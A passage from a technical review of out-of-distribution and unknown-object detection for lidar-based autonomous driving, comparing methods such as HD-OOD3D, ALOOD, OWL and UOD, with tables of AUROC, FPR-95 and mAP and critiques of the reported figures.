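| Design of Kösel and colleagues | 88.6 | 43.2 | 27.1 | 70.5 |
| HD-OOD3D | 88.6 | 51.1 | 20.0 | 99.7 |

Pooling clearly helps. Focal loss has mixed effects on the first three measures and lowers AUPR-E. The older design beats HD-OOD3D in both FPR-95 and AUPR-E. The case for HD-OOD3D depends on AUPR-S, in the last column, where Soum-Fontez and colleagues interpret the older design's 70.5% as a sign that its classifier harms performance on known objects.

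The 70.5% is not a result of the rescaling method, because that classifier was trained on true labels, without any rescaled objects. Kösel and colleagues reported 99.7% for the rescaling method on nuScenes, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues obtained an AUPR-S of 99.4% when they trained on rescaled objects.

Even for a classifier trained on true labels, 70.5% is almost certainly an error. Suppose a test contains P known and N unknown objects, and a score makes the worst possible mistake by rating every unknown object as more familiar than every known one. The k-th known object in the ranking then has a precision of k/(k + N), and averaging over all known objects gives approximately

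lowest possible AUPR-S = 1 − (N/P) · ln(1 + P/N)

The Argoverse 2 labels contain 49 known objects for every unknown one, which puts the minimum at 92%. Leaving out scans without unknown objects changes the ratio, but the minimum would still be 74% with nine known objects per unknown one. A classifier with an AUROC of 88.6% is also far from the worst possible ranking. The figure may be low because many objects had exactly the same score and the program skipped part of the curve. Focal loss produces less extreme scores, which would also explain why the figure is higher when it is used. Whatever the cause, the column is not good evidence against the older design.

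The AUROC of HD-OOD3D is also uncertain. The paper reports 88.6% in the ablation and the study of cut-offs, but 86.8% in the comparisons with other methods and with artificial training data, although the other three measures are identical. The two figures differ only in the order of their digits, which suggests a typing error, but the paper does not show which is correct.

### Five substitutes for real unknown objects

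Soum-Fontez and colleagues then trained their classifier without the true labels, using five kinds of substitute:

- **Gaussian noise.** Random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, added to the feature vectors of known objects.
- **Inserted shapes.** Between 15 and 25 computer models of objects such as chairs, lamps and vases, taken from the ModelNet collection. The program samples 200 points on each surface, thins them out, and gives them intensities typical of Argoverse 2.
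- **Blended objects.** A method called PointMixup pairs the points of two known objects and moves each point 30% to 70% of the way towards its partner. Each object with at least five points has a 20% chance of replacement by a blend.
- **Resizing.** Known objects rescaled along all three axes, similar to the method of Kösel and colleagues.
- **Top-5 labelling.** The detector's five most confident boxes in each scan that overlap no labelled known object, all treated as unknown.

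The table also includes ODIN, the best score computed from logits on this dataset, which needs no training. All figures are in per cent.

| Source of unknown examples | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 84.5 | 3.7 |
| Inserted shapes | 70.6 | 78.7 | 5.0 |
| Blended objects | 72.1 | 72.4 | 7.4 |
| Resizing | 77.2 | 75.3 | 6.3 |
| Top-5 labelling | 81.9 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
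| True labels | 86.8 | 51.1 | 20.0 |
| None (ODIN) | 85.9 | 61.6 | 9.8 |

ODIN beats all five substitutes on all three measures. Soum-Fontez and colleagues conclude that an added classifier outperforms scores computed from logits, but on Argoverse 2 this is true only of classifiers trained with labels for the same classes that appear in the test. The best evidence that training on artificial unknown objects helps is still the nuScenes result with the voxel detector.

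Resizing has the second-best AUROC among the substitutes, but blended objects have better FPR-95 and AUPR-E. The ranking of the two is uncertain because the text gives blended objects an FPR-95 of 77.6% and an AUPR-E of 4.6%, which would make them worse than resizing on every measure.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute the weak result for inserted shapes to the difference between synthetic and real objects, and they are probably right. They sample points across an object's whole surface and do not mention removing those on the far side, which a lidar could not detect. They also scale every shape to between one and four times a standard size, so a vase can be as large as a wardrobe. A classifier can separate such objects from real cars without learning much about real unknown objects such as strollers.

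Resizing did much worse on Argoverse 2 than on nuScenes, where its AUROC was 89.0%. A harder dataset can't fully explain the drop, because ODIN fell only from 87.8% to 85.9%. One likely reason is that shrunken known objects are better stand-ins for the carts and debris in nuScenes than for the school buses and message board trailers in Argoverse 2. The two studies also used different classifiers and evaluation settings, which may have contributed to the drop.

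More varied ways of generating artificial objects might work better. Three methods that score individual points generate their outliers differently. *LiON* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies their category, size and sampling pattern. Li and colleagues derive theirs from the input scans with Perlin noise, a smoothly varying random pattern. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* raises points in the scan.

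### The gap to true labels

A classifier trained with true labels has seen school buses and dogs labelled as unknown, and is then tested on more school buses and dogs. Its result is therefore a rough upper limit for this design and detector, and does not show how well the classifier would handle types of object it was not trained on.

The gap between a labelling method and the ceiling set by true labels indicates how much the classifier could gain from better training examples. Top-5 labelling trails true labels by 17 points in FPR-95 and by 4.9 points in AUROC, or 6.7 if the AUROC ceiling is really 88.6%. Its AUPR-E is less than half that of true labels. Better examples would therefore help most among the boxes that look most suspicious, which is where a vehicle would use the score.

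Even when trained with true labels for real unknown objects, HD-OOD3D accepts 51% of unknown objects as known at the usual threshold, so more realistic artificial objects are unlikely to fix this. The older design accepts 43.2% of them when trained with the same labels, so part of the problem lies in the classifier. Much of the rest may lie in the classifier's input, because CenterPoint learned its features to separate known classes from background, and some objects return too few points to identify.

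### What top-5 labelling teaches

Top-5 labelling, the best of the substitutes, needs no artificial objects. Kösel and colleagues object that it assumes the training scans contain unknown objects and that the detector can localise them. Soum-Fontez and colleagues openly accepted the first assumption. They kept the scans with unknown objects for top-5 labelling and removed them for the other substitutes, so the classifier trained with top-5 labelling had more data and could learn from the classes in the test.

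The assumption is reasonable for a company with a large archive of recordings, because streets contain many unlabelled objects. It does not help with objects that never appear in the archive or that the detector never draws a box around.

Top-5 labelling may benefit less from real unknown objects than the objection implies. The validation set has 28,271 unknown objects in 23,547 scans, or 1.2 per scan. Even at the loosest cut-offs, only 38.9% of them had a matching detection, or about 0.5 per scan. If the training scans are similar, fewer than one in ten of the top-5 labels can belong to an object from the held-out classes. The rest must go to false detections and to objects in neither the known nor the held-out classes, such as dustbins.

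Soum-Fontez and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per scan and found 5 best on every measure. They note that 5 is close to the average number of unknown objects per scan, but this can be consistent with the validation counts only if the average excludes the many scans with no unknown objects.

The classifier may therefore be learning mainly what the detector's mistakes look like, much as LS-VOS does from real false detections. Training it on top-5 labels from scans with none of the held-out classes would test this. If the AUROC stayed near 82%, the method would not need the test classes in its training scans, and the objection would be much weaker.

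## Comparing lidar features with language and camera models

The added classifiers described so far all train on examples of unknown objects, such as rescaled cars or boxes that match no label. ALOOD, the 2026 method by Kösel and colleagues, trains only on known objects and flags any object that matches none of their names. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web to place each image's vector close to its caption's, so a user can classify a new photo by finding the sentence with the nearest vector. ALOOD uses only the text half of CLIP and needs no camera images.

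### How ALOOD computes its score

CenterPoint stays frozen. Two added convolutional layers adapt its bird's-eye-view feature map, and the program reads a vector f at the centre of each box by interpolation, as the rescaling method does. It also takes the largest value of each feature anywhere in the map. This gives a vector f_scene for the whole scan, and the program mixes a little of it into each object's features:

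f′ = 0.9 · f + 0.1 · f_scene

A linear layer expands the seven numbers of the box to 64. The program appends these to f′ to form a vector u, and a second linear layer maps u into CLIP's text space:

v = W u + c

During training, the program writes a sentence about each labelled object. It picks at random between a short form, "This object is a pedestrian", and a longer one that adds position, dimensions and heading. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the sentence into a vector t. The similarity of object and sentence is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

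cos(v, t) = v · t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

For a batch of N objects, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σ_{j in Pᵢ} ln [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σᵣ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵣ)/τ) ]

where Pᵢ is the set of objects in the batch with the same class as object i, and τ is a learned temperature. The loss falls as v turns towards sentences about the object's own class and away from sentences about other classes.

The loss treats every sentence about the right class as an equally good match. If a batch contains two cars and a pedestrian, the loss for a car is lowest (ln 2, or 0.69) when the car is equally close to both car sentences. The loss therefore doesn't train the network to match a car with the sentence that gives its own position. The longer sentences probably help by making the targets more varied, which is also how Kösel and colleagues explain it.

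For use on the road, the developer computes one text vector t_k in advance for each known class, from the short sentence. The vehicle never has to run CLIP. The score of a detection is

S = ‖v‖ · max over k of cos(v, t_k)

and a low value suggests an unknown object.

The norm ‖v‖ strongly affects the score. Suppose a car's vector has length 12 and a highest cosine of 0.30, while a stroller's has length 7 and a highest cosine of 0.28. Multiplying length by cosine gives scores of 3.6 and about 2.0. When Kösel and colleagues plotted the scores of real detections without the norm, known and unknown objects overlapped heavily. Multiplying by the norm separated them better, whether the other factor was the largest cosine, softmax or energy. They attribute this to the network having seen only known objects in training. But the loss depends only on angles, so it never sets the length of v directly,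 and it is unclear whether the lengths would stay informative with a different lidar.

### Results on nuScenes

Kösel and colleagues compared ALOOD with the rescaling method and the scores computed from logits, using both versions of CenterPoint. All figures are percentages.

| Score | Voxels: FPR-95 | AUROC | AUPR-E | Pillars: FPR-95 | AUROC | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.00 | 85.10 | 7.91 | 70.48 | 85.21 | 10.20 |
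| Maximum softmax | 44.60 | 88.87 | 13.74 | 45.99 | 90.44 | 19.26 |
| ODIN | 48.63 | 87.82 | 11.05 | 56.46 | 88.84 | 14.37 |
| MaxLogit | 55.85 | 85.89 | 10.02 | 66.90 | 85.64 | 11.22 |
| Energy | 73.80 | 82.15 | 5.27 | 89.17 | 78.76 | 5.72 |
| Rescaling | 36.96 | 88.96 | 24.68 | 66.74 | 84.17 | 10.17 |
| ALOOD | 37.26 | 90.15 | 21.52 | 38.78 | 91.18 | 24.66 |

ALOOD also has the highest AUPR-S on both detectors, although every method scores above 99.3% on that measure.

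ALOOD and rescaling perform similarly on the voxel detector, though rescaling puts more real unknown objects among its highest scores. On the pillar detector, rescaling falls behind softmax while ALOOD keeps its lead. Kösel and colleagues conclude that ALOOD generalises better without special tuning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rescaling because they chose its scaling factors, feature layer and short training using the voxel detector. They also chose ALOOD's design on that detector, so ALOOD's pillar result is less affected by tuning on the test scans and is better evidence for the method than its voxel result.

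ALOOD has a small advantage over softmax. By the earlier calculation for nuScenes, about 22% of ALOOD's flags would be correct, compared with 20% for softmax on the voxel detector.

### How much of the gain comes from language

Removing parts of the method suggests that the box contributes much more than the text. These results are percentages for the voxel detector.

| Inputs to the linear map | FPR-95 | AUROC | AUPR-E |
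|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features only | 46.20 | 87.98 | 12.89 |
| Adapted features | 47.72 | 87.83 | 11.64 |
| Adapted features and scene | 46.39 | 88.71 | 13.10 |
| Adapted features and box | 37.30 | 90.05 | 20.23 |
| Frozen features, scene and box | 40.18 | 89.09 | 18.22 |
| All | 37.26 | 90.15 | 21.52 |

All three versions of ALOOD without the bounding box do slightly worse than plain softmax, although they train against the same sentences as the full method. Adding the box lowers FPR-95 by about nine points. The box hardly helped the rescaling method, which trained on distorted boxes, whereas ALOOD trains only on real ones.

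The formula for the score also leaves little room for language. The cosine divides by the norm of v and the score multiplies by it, so the two cancel:

S = max over k of v · t_k / ‖t_k‖

Since v is a linear function of u, each of the ten values inside the maximum is a weighted sum of the numbers in u plus a constant. An ordinary linear classifier with ten outputs computes the same thing, and S is its MaxLogit. As long as the ten text vectors are linearly independent, they don't restrict what the weights can be. Language can therefore influence which weights training produces, but the finished network can't compute anything that a plain linear classifier couldn't.

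ALOOD passes the box's seven numbers through two linear layers, so a longer box raises or lowers each class's score in proportion to its length. ALOOD can therefore learn that long boxes suit buses, but it can't learn from the box alone that a pedestrian box is suspicious if it is either much taller or much shorter than usual.

There is some evidence that the sentences help training. Using only the short ones raised FPR-95 from 37.3% to 38.6% and lowered AUPR-E from 21.5% to 18.4%. Changing the wording had a similarly small effect, with FPR-95 ranging from 37.0% to 38.0% across three phrasings. Replacing the single linear layer that maps into text space with several, without a nonlinear step between them, raised FPR-95 to 42.5%. Such a stack can't compute anything that one layer can't, so the five-point difference must come from how the layers trained. Kösel and colleagues don't report the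 spread between runs, so the smaller effects of the sentences are hard to distinguish from chance.

A direct test would be to replace the text vectors with random ones, one per class, and add noise to imitate the varied sentences. If AUROC stayed near 90%, ALOOD's performance would come from a new classifier that takes the box into account. Kösel and colleagues did not run this control. The score also does not use CLIP's wider vocabulary. CLIP has a vector for "stroller", but ALOOD compares each object only with the ten known classes.

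### Detectors that accept new class names

Open-vocabulary 3D detection does use that wider vocabulary. The detector outputs a vector for each object that a user can compare with any text. Nobody has a large collection of captioned point clouds, so researchers connect point clouds to text through camera images recorded at the same time as the lidar scans.

Hess, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *LidarCLIP*, trained a lidar network to copy CLIP's image vectors. They used the ONCE dataset, which has seven camera images per scene, and kept only the points visible in each image. With z_L as the lidar vector, z_I as the image vector and d as their length of 768 numbers, the loss is

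L = (1/d) · ‖z_L − z_I‖²

One experiment classified individual objects by averaging the lidar features inside hand-labelled boxes and comparing the result with the names of the five ONCE classes. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 43.6% for the lidar features, 58.6% for CLIP on image crops and 60.8% for both together, compared with 20% for chance. Counted over all objects, the figures were 62.1%, 67.1% and 73.3%. Because the boxes were already labelled, this experiment measures only classification. In a separate test of searching for scenes that contain a given kind of object, the lidar network was much better than CLIP on images at finding cyclists. It confused trucks with buses, which look more alike in a point cloud than in a photo.

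A detector also has to find the objects. *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (Najibi, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes UP-VL, which makes its own training boxes without human labels. UP-VL gives each lidar point the image features of the pixel it falls on, groups the points into clusters, and tracks each cluster over time. By combining views of an object from several sides, it can fit a box around the whole object, including parts hidden in individual scans.

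PointPillars then trains on these boxes with a single class, "object", and learns to predict each point's image features. After training, it needs only lidar. Each point gets the requested name closest to its predicted features, and each box gets the most common name among its points. On Waymo, with vehicles as one class and pedestrians and cyclists as another, mAP was 35.8%, compared with 27.6% for a version that skipped this training and took the features directly from the cameras.

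Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions*, argue that matching single points to pixels is brittle, because a small calibration error or a pole in front of a car can give a point the wrong features. They instead match clusters of points to image regions, and discard a cluster if another object hides it from the camera. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash writes captions for each region, describing the object's type, appearance, surroundings and action. The lidar network learns to predict both the image features and the captions' text vectors.

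With the same automatic boxes as UP-VL, this raised mAP on Waymo to 44.5%. Image features and captions performed almost equally well. In a version of the test that scored boxes as seen from above, image features alone gave 44.8%, captions alone 45.7% and both together 47.3%. The choice of regions mattered more. The result fell to 32.3% when the network learned image features only from regions with human labels, so unlabelled objects and background were useful for training.

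### From camera proposals to lidar boxes

Another group of methods starts with a camera detector that accepts text. *Just Add Geometry* (2025) proposes a method that trains no new model, taking class names from the camera detections and using geometry to turn the detections into 3D boxes. *OV-SCAN* (Chow, Riddell and colleagues, 2025) uses such boxes to train a lidar detector. The camera detector Grounding DINO searches the images for a list of class names, and OV-SCAN pairs each detection with a cluster of lidar points. It then searches, within size limits set for the class, for the 3D box that encloses the most points, lines up with the visible edges and overlaps the camera's box when projected into the image.

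Chow and colleagues use all of these boxes to train the detector to find objects, but only clear views to train it to name them, because a half-hidden truck or a distant pedestrian covers too few pixels for a reliable image vector. This selection improves the training data, but the part of the detector that names objects gets no examples of the ones that are hardest to name.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. The method prompts SAM3, a model that outlines every instance of a named object in an image, with thirteen names, such as "bus" and "excavator". It then collects the lidar points inside each outline and drops those too far in front of or behind the rest. For most classes, it completes the box using the class's typical size, which comes from labelled nuScenes boxes, so it still relies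 on some labelled data.

They then varied the source of the 3D positions while keeping the outlines fixed. Positions estimated from camera images gave an mAP of 18.3%, and lidar points gave 29.8%. Using boxes from a trained CenterPoint where they matched raised it to 41.3%. Poor placement is therefore the largest weakness, but naming errors also limit the result. SAM3 found 79.5% of trailers under the right name, yet their AP was 0.9%, partly because the same trailer often had a more confident outline labelled "truck".

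| Method | Cameras in use | Training boxes | Test | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-VL | no | automatic | Waymo | 35.8% |
| Image features and captions | no | automatic | Waymo | 44.5% |
| Image features and captions | no | human, without class names | nuScenes | 36.9% |
| SAM3 outlines and lidar points | yes | none | nuScenes | 29.8% |
| CenterPoint, fixed classes | no | human, with class names | nuScenes | 59.6% |

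Waymo and nuScenes count correct boxes differently, so only rows from the same dataset are comparable.

### Requesting a class and noticing an unnamed object

These tests measure how well a developer can do without human labels. The figures provide little evidence about unknown objects, because all the tests use ordinary classes. Cars and pedestrians are "novel" here only because the lidar detector had no human labels for them, and the image models had been trained on huge numbers of images of both.

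Deniz and Koçyiğit acknowledge that they tested their method only on the ten nuScenes classes, and they call for benchmarks with labels for strollers, ambulances and road debris. The nuScenes benchmark for unknown objects already has labels for all three. Querying an open-vocabulary detector for those names would be an easy and informative experiment.

Even a good result would show only that the system can find a stroller when someone asks for one. A vehicle also needs to react to things nobody thought to list. Assigning each box the closest requested name makes this worse. If the list contains "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", a fallen scaffold is labeled as one of the three. A developer can reject boxes whose highest similarity is too low, but that similarity is then another OOD score, and its threshold is just as hard to choose.

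Longer lists of names help with foreseeable objects but take more computation, because SAM3 has to run a separate query for each additional name. With thirteen names, Deniz and Koçyiğit needed about an hour to process 6,019 sets of six images on one data-centre GPU, or 0.6 seconds per set. Detectors that compare a stored vector with text avoid most of this extra computation, since a new name adds only one more comparison per object.

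The boxes can still depend on a list of classes. For the nuScenes test, Huang, Zhu and colleagues trained the part of the detector that finds objects on human-drawn boxes with the class names removed. If those boxes cover only the ten evaluated classes, the training treats a stroller as background. The detector could then fail to draw a box around a stroller, even if it recognises the word "stroller".

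Najibi and colleagues list kinds of background instead of kinds of objects. They name eleven, including road, vegetation, wall and fence, and discard a cluster only if more than 99% of its points resemble one of them. They treat every remaining cluster as an object for training, whether or not it has a name. This comes closer to detecting unexpected objects, though a sheet of cardboard on the road might resemble "road" closely enough to be discarded.

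### Darkness and gaps in camera coverage

A method that needs cameras while driving loses much of lidar's advantage at night. Lidar supplies its own light, whereas Hess and colleagues name darkness, glare and water spray as basic limits of cameras. If SAM3 doesn't detect a dark-clothed pedestrian, it produces no outline, and the method makes no box from the lidar points on that pedestrian. The method also misses objects outside the cameras' view. Waymo's five cameras cover 270 degrees, which leaves a quarter of the surroundings without an image.

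Conversely, the camera can see an object that returns few lidar points. Deniz and Koçyiğit use single scans and require at least three lidar points inside an outline. By the earlier formula, an object half a metre wide and 0.4 metres high returns three points only up to about 22 metres from the nuScenes lidar. Their method placed a bounding box within 4 metres of 94% of objects closer than 15 metres. The share was only 55% for objects beyond 30 metres, and 33% for those that were also mostly hidden.

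They also tried using the cameras to check CenterPoint's detections, which seems a safer way to combine the sensors. If the outlines overlapping a box all have a different name from the box, the program multiplies the box's confidence by 0.85, and if no outline overlaps it, by 0.6. This raised CenterPoint's mAP from 59.6% to 63.0%. If SAM3 found nothing there, the confidence of a bike rack reported as a pedestrian would drop from 0.86 to 0.52, but so would that of a real pedestrian whom the camera missed in the dark. Deniz and Koçyiğit break down their results by distance and visibility but not by lighting, so the size of this risk is unknown.

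UP-VL and the method of Huang, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem while driving, because they use images only in training. Their networks process points behind the vehicle in the same way as points in front. But what they learn still depends on the cameras. UP-VL has image features only for points that a camera captured, and Huang, Zhu and colleagues discard clusters closer than 5 metres or farther than 50 metres. After training, the detector has to infer from shape alone what the image model recognised partly from colour and texture, and a distant object may return too few points to show much of its shape.

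## Finding unknown objects that receive no box

Only about a quarter of the unknown objects in Argoverse 2 had a matching CenterPoint detection. Methods that only score existing boxes cannot flag the rest, so finding them requires new boxes. Researchers have generated these boxes from the detector's most uncertain detections, clusters of leftover points, the output of networks trained to find objects of any class, and motion.

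These methods don't help if the lidar recorded almost no points on the object. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) examines which labelled objects five lidar detectors found on snowy roads. In the WADS-3D dataset, recall correlated most strongly with an object's point count and distance (rank correlations of about 0.3 and −0.3) and less with the weather itself. In the CADC dataset, recall was also higher for objects that returned stronger echoes. All the objects belonged to classes the detectors had trained on.

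### Starting from doubtful boxes

In *Open-set 3D Object Detection*, Cen, Yun and colleagues (2021) observed that a detector often labels one unknown object as several known ones. Their detector boxed a golf cart as two pedestrians and a cyclist, all with low confidence. Relabelling those boxes "unknown" would produce three objects instead of one, each the wrong size, because the boxes stay close to the detector's preset anchors. Their method therefore uses low-confidence boxes only to decide where to look for unknown objects.

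It starts by replacing the detector's classifier with distances. Each of the C known classes has a fixed prototype m_t, a vector with C in position t and zeros elsewhere. The network turns each box into a vector f, and the probability of class t is

p_t = exp(−‖f − m_t‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f − m_k‖²)

Cen and colleagues expected known objects to gather near their prototypes and unknown objects to stay in the middle. The sum of the distances

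EDS = Σ ‖f − m_t‖²

should then be low for unknown objects. With three classes, a vector exactly on the car prototype (3, 0, 0) has a sum of 36, and one in the middle at (1, 1, 1) has a sum of 18.

The training loss, −ln p for the correct class, doesn't guarantee this arrangement, because adding the same number to every element of f leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) both give each class a probability of one third, but the second has a sum of 54 and would be scored as more familiar than a perfect car. In the experiments, the sum still worked better than the highest probability.

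Next, the program finds the object's points. It picks a random point inside each low-scoring box and, within 4 or 5 metres of it, grows a cluster by adding neighbouring points that pass an angle test like the one that helped build CODA. As printed, the test joins two points when the line between them is within 65° of the laser beam. That would split a flat surface facing the sensor and join objects standing one behind the other, so the formula or the inequality probably contains an error. The program then draws a tight box around each cluster and, where boxes overlap, keeps the larger ones.

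Cen and colleagues tested this on KITTI, with vans and trucks as the unknown classes, and on UDI, a private dataset from an industrial park. The UDI test has about 12,000 known objects and 600 unknown ones, which are all golf carts or forklifts. Their method's AP for unknown objects on UDI was 13.2%, compared with 3.0% for relabelling boxes with low softmax confidence and 61.7% for a detector trained with labels for the unknown classes. On KITTI the three figures were 9.7%, 3.9% and 80.6%. Clustering helped more than either of the other changes, raising AP from 8.3% to 13.2% on UDI and from 5.8% to 9.7% on KITTI. The mAP for known classes hardly changed on UDI but fell from 70.5% to 66.8% on KITTI.

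Even these modest results depend on a lenient test. A box counts as correct if its overlap with an unknown object, measured by volume, is at least 0.1. A pedestrian-sized box of 0.8 by 0.6 by 1.73 metres, placed inside a golf cart of 2.4 by 1.2 by 1.8 metres, would pass with an overlap of 0.16.

The method also needs the detector to produce at least one box on the object, even a bad one. It can repair three bad boxes on a golf cart, but if the detector produced no box there, the method doesn't search for the cart's points.

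### Grouping the leftover points

A system that assigns every lidar point to some class or object can find unknown objects without an initial box. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that first identifies the points belonging to known classes and then groups the remaining points.

Their network gives each point a vector φ of F numbers. It also gives each detected known object, and the road, a typical vector μ_k and a spread σ_k. The score for assigning a point to k is

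−‖φ − μ_k‖² / (2σ_k²) − (F/2) ln σ_k²

A learned constant competes with these scores. If it is higher than all of them, the point counts as unknown. A clustering program called DBSCAN then joins unknown points that have enough close neighbours, using a distance that mixes position x with the learned vector:

d² = β‖x − x′‖² + (1 − β)‖φ − φ′‖²

The learned vectors help separate neighbouring objects. In an experiment that used true labels to remove the known points, clustering by position alone recovered 63.9% of the unknown objects, clustering by the learned vectors recovered 75.8%, and clustering by both recovered 79.6%.

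Wong and colleagues used two datasets that they did not release. TOR4D contains 6,500 drives in North American cities, with training labels for vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road. Annotators also outlined 10,127 unknown objects in its test drives. Rare4D, used only for testing, adds 289 rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses. The method recovered 71.3% of the unknown objects in TOR4D and 66.5% of those in Rare4D. An object counts as recovered if it and a cluster share more than half of their combined points.

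They did not count false alarms, because their annotators labelled only removable objects. A flag fixed to a building has no label, so outlining it would wrongly count as an error. But leaving out false alarms hides a serious weakness. When Cen and colleagues put boxes around the clusters from an adapted version of this method, its AP for unknown objects was 1.1% on both UDI and KITTI, and it reported trees and walls as unknown objects.

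Lidar panoptic segmentation gives every point a class, including points on trees and walls, and separates countable objects, such as cars, from one another. Chakravarthy, Ganesina and colleagues (2024), in *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World*, add a catch-all class, "other", and train it on rare classes from the SemanticKITTI dataset. They test on KITTI-360, which was recorded in other parts of the same city with the same kind of lidar but has more labelled classes.

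OWL clusters all points that the network labels as countable objects or as "other". It recovered 45.1% of the unknown objects in KITTI-360, while a standard network for this task recovered 2.0%, or 6.0% with a lower threshold. On known classes, OWL's panoptic quality (which combines precision, recall and overlap) was 59.4%, compared with 56.1% for the standard network. The figures for unknown objects again leave out false alarms.

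A later system, described in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), uses evidential uncertainty to pick out unknown objects. The paper reports better results than earlier open-set methods on KITTI-360 and nuScenes.

### Merged, split and deleted objects

Clustering by distance needs a limit on how far apart neighbouring points of one object may be, and no single limit suits a whole scan. At 20 metres, rows from the nuScenes lidar are 0.46 metres apart. A limit of 0.32 metres would therefore cut a standing person into three or four horizontal strips, while a limit of 1.25 metres would join the person to the stroller they are pushing.

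OWL tries six limits between those two values. The largest limit produces large clusters, and each smaller one divides them further, giving a tree of possible objects. A second network scores how much each cluster resembles a complete object. OWL then chooses the division whose lowest-scoring cluster has the highest score. Suppose the person and stroller score 0.6 as one cluster, and 0.9 and 0.7 as two. The lower score after splitting is 0.7, which is higher than 0.6, so OWL splits them. If the stroller alone scored only 0.4, OWL would keep them together.

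This rule can fail on unfamiliar objects because the scoring network learns only from known ones. If the network gives an unfamiliar object a low score, the rule can merge it with its neighbour. *ElC-OIS* (2023), which also clusters unknown objects in lidar scans, warns that a learned measure of what counts as an object may overfit to the known ones. OWL sometimes merged neighbouring poles and signs.

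With perfect point labels, the tree and the scoring network recovered 97.2% of the labelled objects in SemanticKITTI, with 99.4% precision. Chakravarthy and colleagues conclude that grouping is nearly solved and that labelling the points is the bottleneck. Their conclusion is convincing for cars and pedestrians in a dense 64-beam scan, but the scoring network was trained on those objects.

Many clustering programs remove the ground first, because the road would otherwise connect everything standing on it. The simplest method fits a plane to the road and removes all points less than, for example, 20 centimetres above it, which also removes a plank 10 centimetres thick at any distance. Small errors in the plane's tilt cause height errors that grow with distance. A plane tilted upwards by 1° is 52 centimetres too high at 30 metres, so a box 40 centimetres high is removed along with the road.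 If the plane tilts downwards by the same amount, the road surface remains and may look like an obstacle. More sophisticated programs follow slopes and bumps, but Nekrasov and colleagues found that one of these, Patchwork++, still removed distant objects.

The problem remains when a network labels the ground. OWL often labelled points on rubbish bins as pavement, and its clustering ignores pavement points. Chakravarthy and colleagues suspect that the network relied on context, because bins usually stand on pavements.

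### Training a detector to find any object

A detector can also learn to draw boxes around objects without classifying them. Ordinary detectors cannot report an object without assigning it a class. In SECOND, a common lidar detector, a box's confidence is its highest class score, so the detector discards a box that scores low for every class.

In *UOD*, Choi, Um and Jeong (2024) add a separate output that predicts whether a box contains an object. To train this output on more than cars, pedestrians and cyclists, they paste chairs, desks, tables, bookshelves and beds into KITTI training scans. The furniture comes from SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor scenes recorded with depth cameras, and they resize half of it. Two further losses train the network to keep the features and class scores of furniture different from those of known objects.

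The tests used real objects from KITTI's "Misc" class and objects pasted in from nuScenes and SUN RGB-D. The furniture pasted in for testing belongs to classes absent from training, such as sofas and bathtubs. All figures are percentages for SECOND, and recall requires an overlap of at least 0.25.

| Unknown objects | Recall, before | Recall, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
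| Indoor furniture, pasted | 25.3 | 67.0 | 84.6 | 96.9 |
| KITTI Misc, real | 35.7 | 48.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Debris, pasted | 11.4 | 31.8 | 87.0 | 95.4 |
| Traffic barriers, pasted | 1.6 | 22.8 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| Traffic cones, pasted | 20.7 | 27.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Animals, pasted | 2.1 | 17.1 | 90.7 | 95.9 |
| Pushable or pullable objects, pasted | 16.3 | 22.4 | 91.4 | 95.0 |

Recall rose by 42 points for the indoor furniture, 13 points for the real objects and 6 to 21 points for the objects from nuScenes. Part of the large gain for furniture probably arises because the SUN RGB-D sofas share the depth camera's point pattern with the training chairs, and both have an "intensity" averaged from the camera's colour values. The real objects are a better guide, though their gain is also slightly inflated because Choi and colleagues drew the sizes for resized furniture from the boxes of the Misc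 class.

The effect on AP for known classes depends on the detector. With PV-RCNN, a more accurate detector than SECOND, AP at KITTI's moderate difficulty fell from 60.6% to 54.5% for pedestrians and from 71.9% to 66.7% for cyclists, while cars lost less than a point. With SECOND, pedestrians gained 1.5 points and cyclists lost 2.5. Six points of pedestrian AP is a large loss for a vehicle, though Choi and colleagues call the losses minor. They attribute much of the loss to high confidence for objects outside the three classes. Large unknown objects and partly hidden ones remained difficult.

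### Lidar proposals for a camera detector

Much recent 3D work instead gets class names from image models. *DDStereo* (2026), a paper on detecting road anomalies with stereo cameras, notes that 3D research has focused almost exclusively on such open-vocabulary methods and has given open-set detection limited attention.

He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, combine the sensors in training. Their system, OS-Det3D, uses lidar to propose boxes and cameras to choose among them. The lidar network trains on known objects, but its objectness score measures how well a box fits, regardless of class:

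s_obj = √(s_centre · s_scale)

Both factors are 1 for a perfect box and fall towards zero as the error grows. With the published settings, a box with the right size and heading but 1 metre off centre has s_centre = 0.37 and s_obj = 0.61. He et al. reason that a network trained to score how well a box fits an object will generalise better than one trained to separate labelled objects from background.

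For each training scan, the program removes proposals that overlap labelled objects and keeps the 30 with the highest scores. It then ranks these by

s = s_obj · (1 − s_fea)

where s_fea is the strength of the camera detector's features inside the box. Strong features suggest a resemblance to a known class, so the ranking favours well-fitting boxes that look unfamiliar. The top ten become training examples of a new class, "unknown", for the camera detector BEVFormer. On the road, the system uses only cameras.

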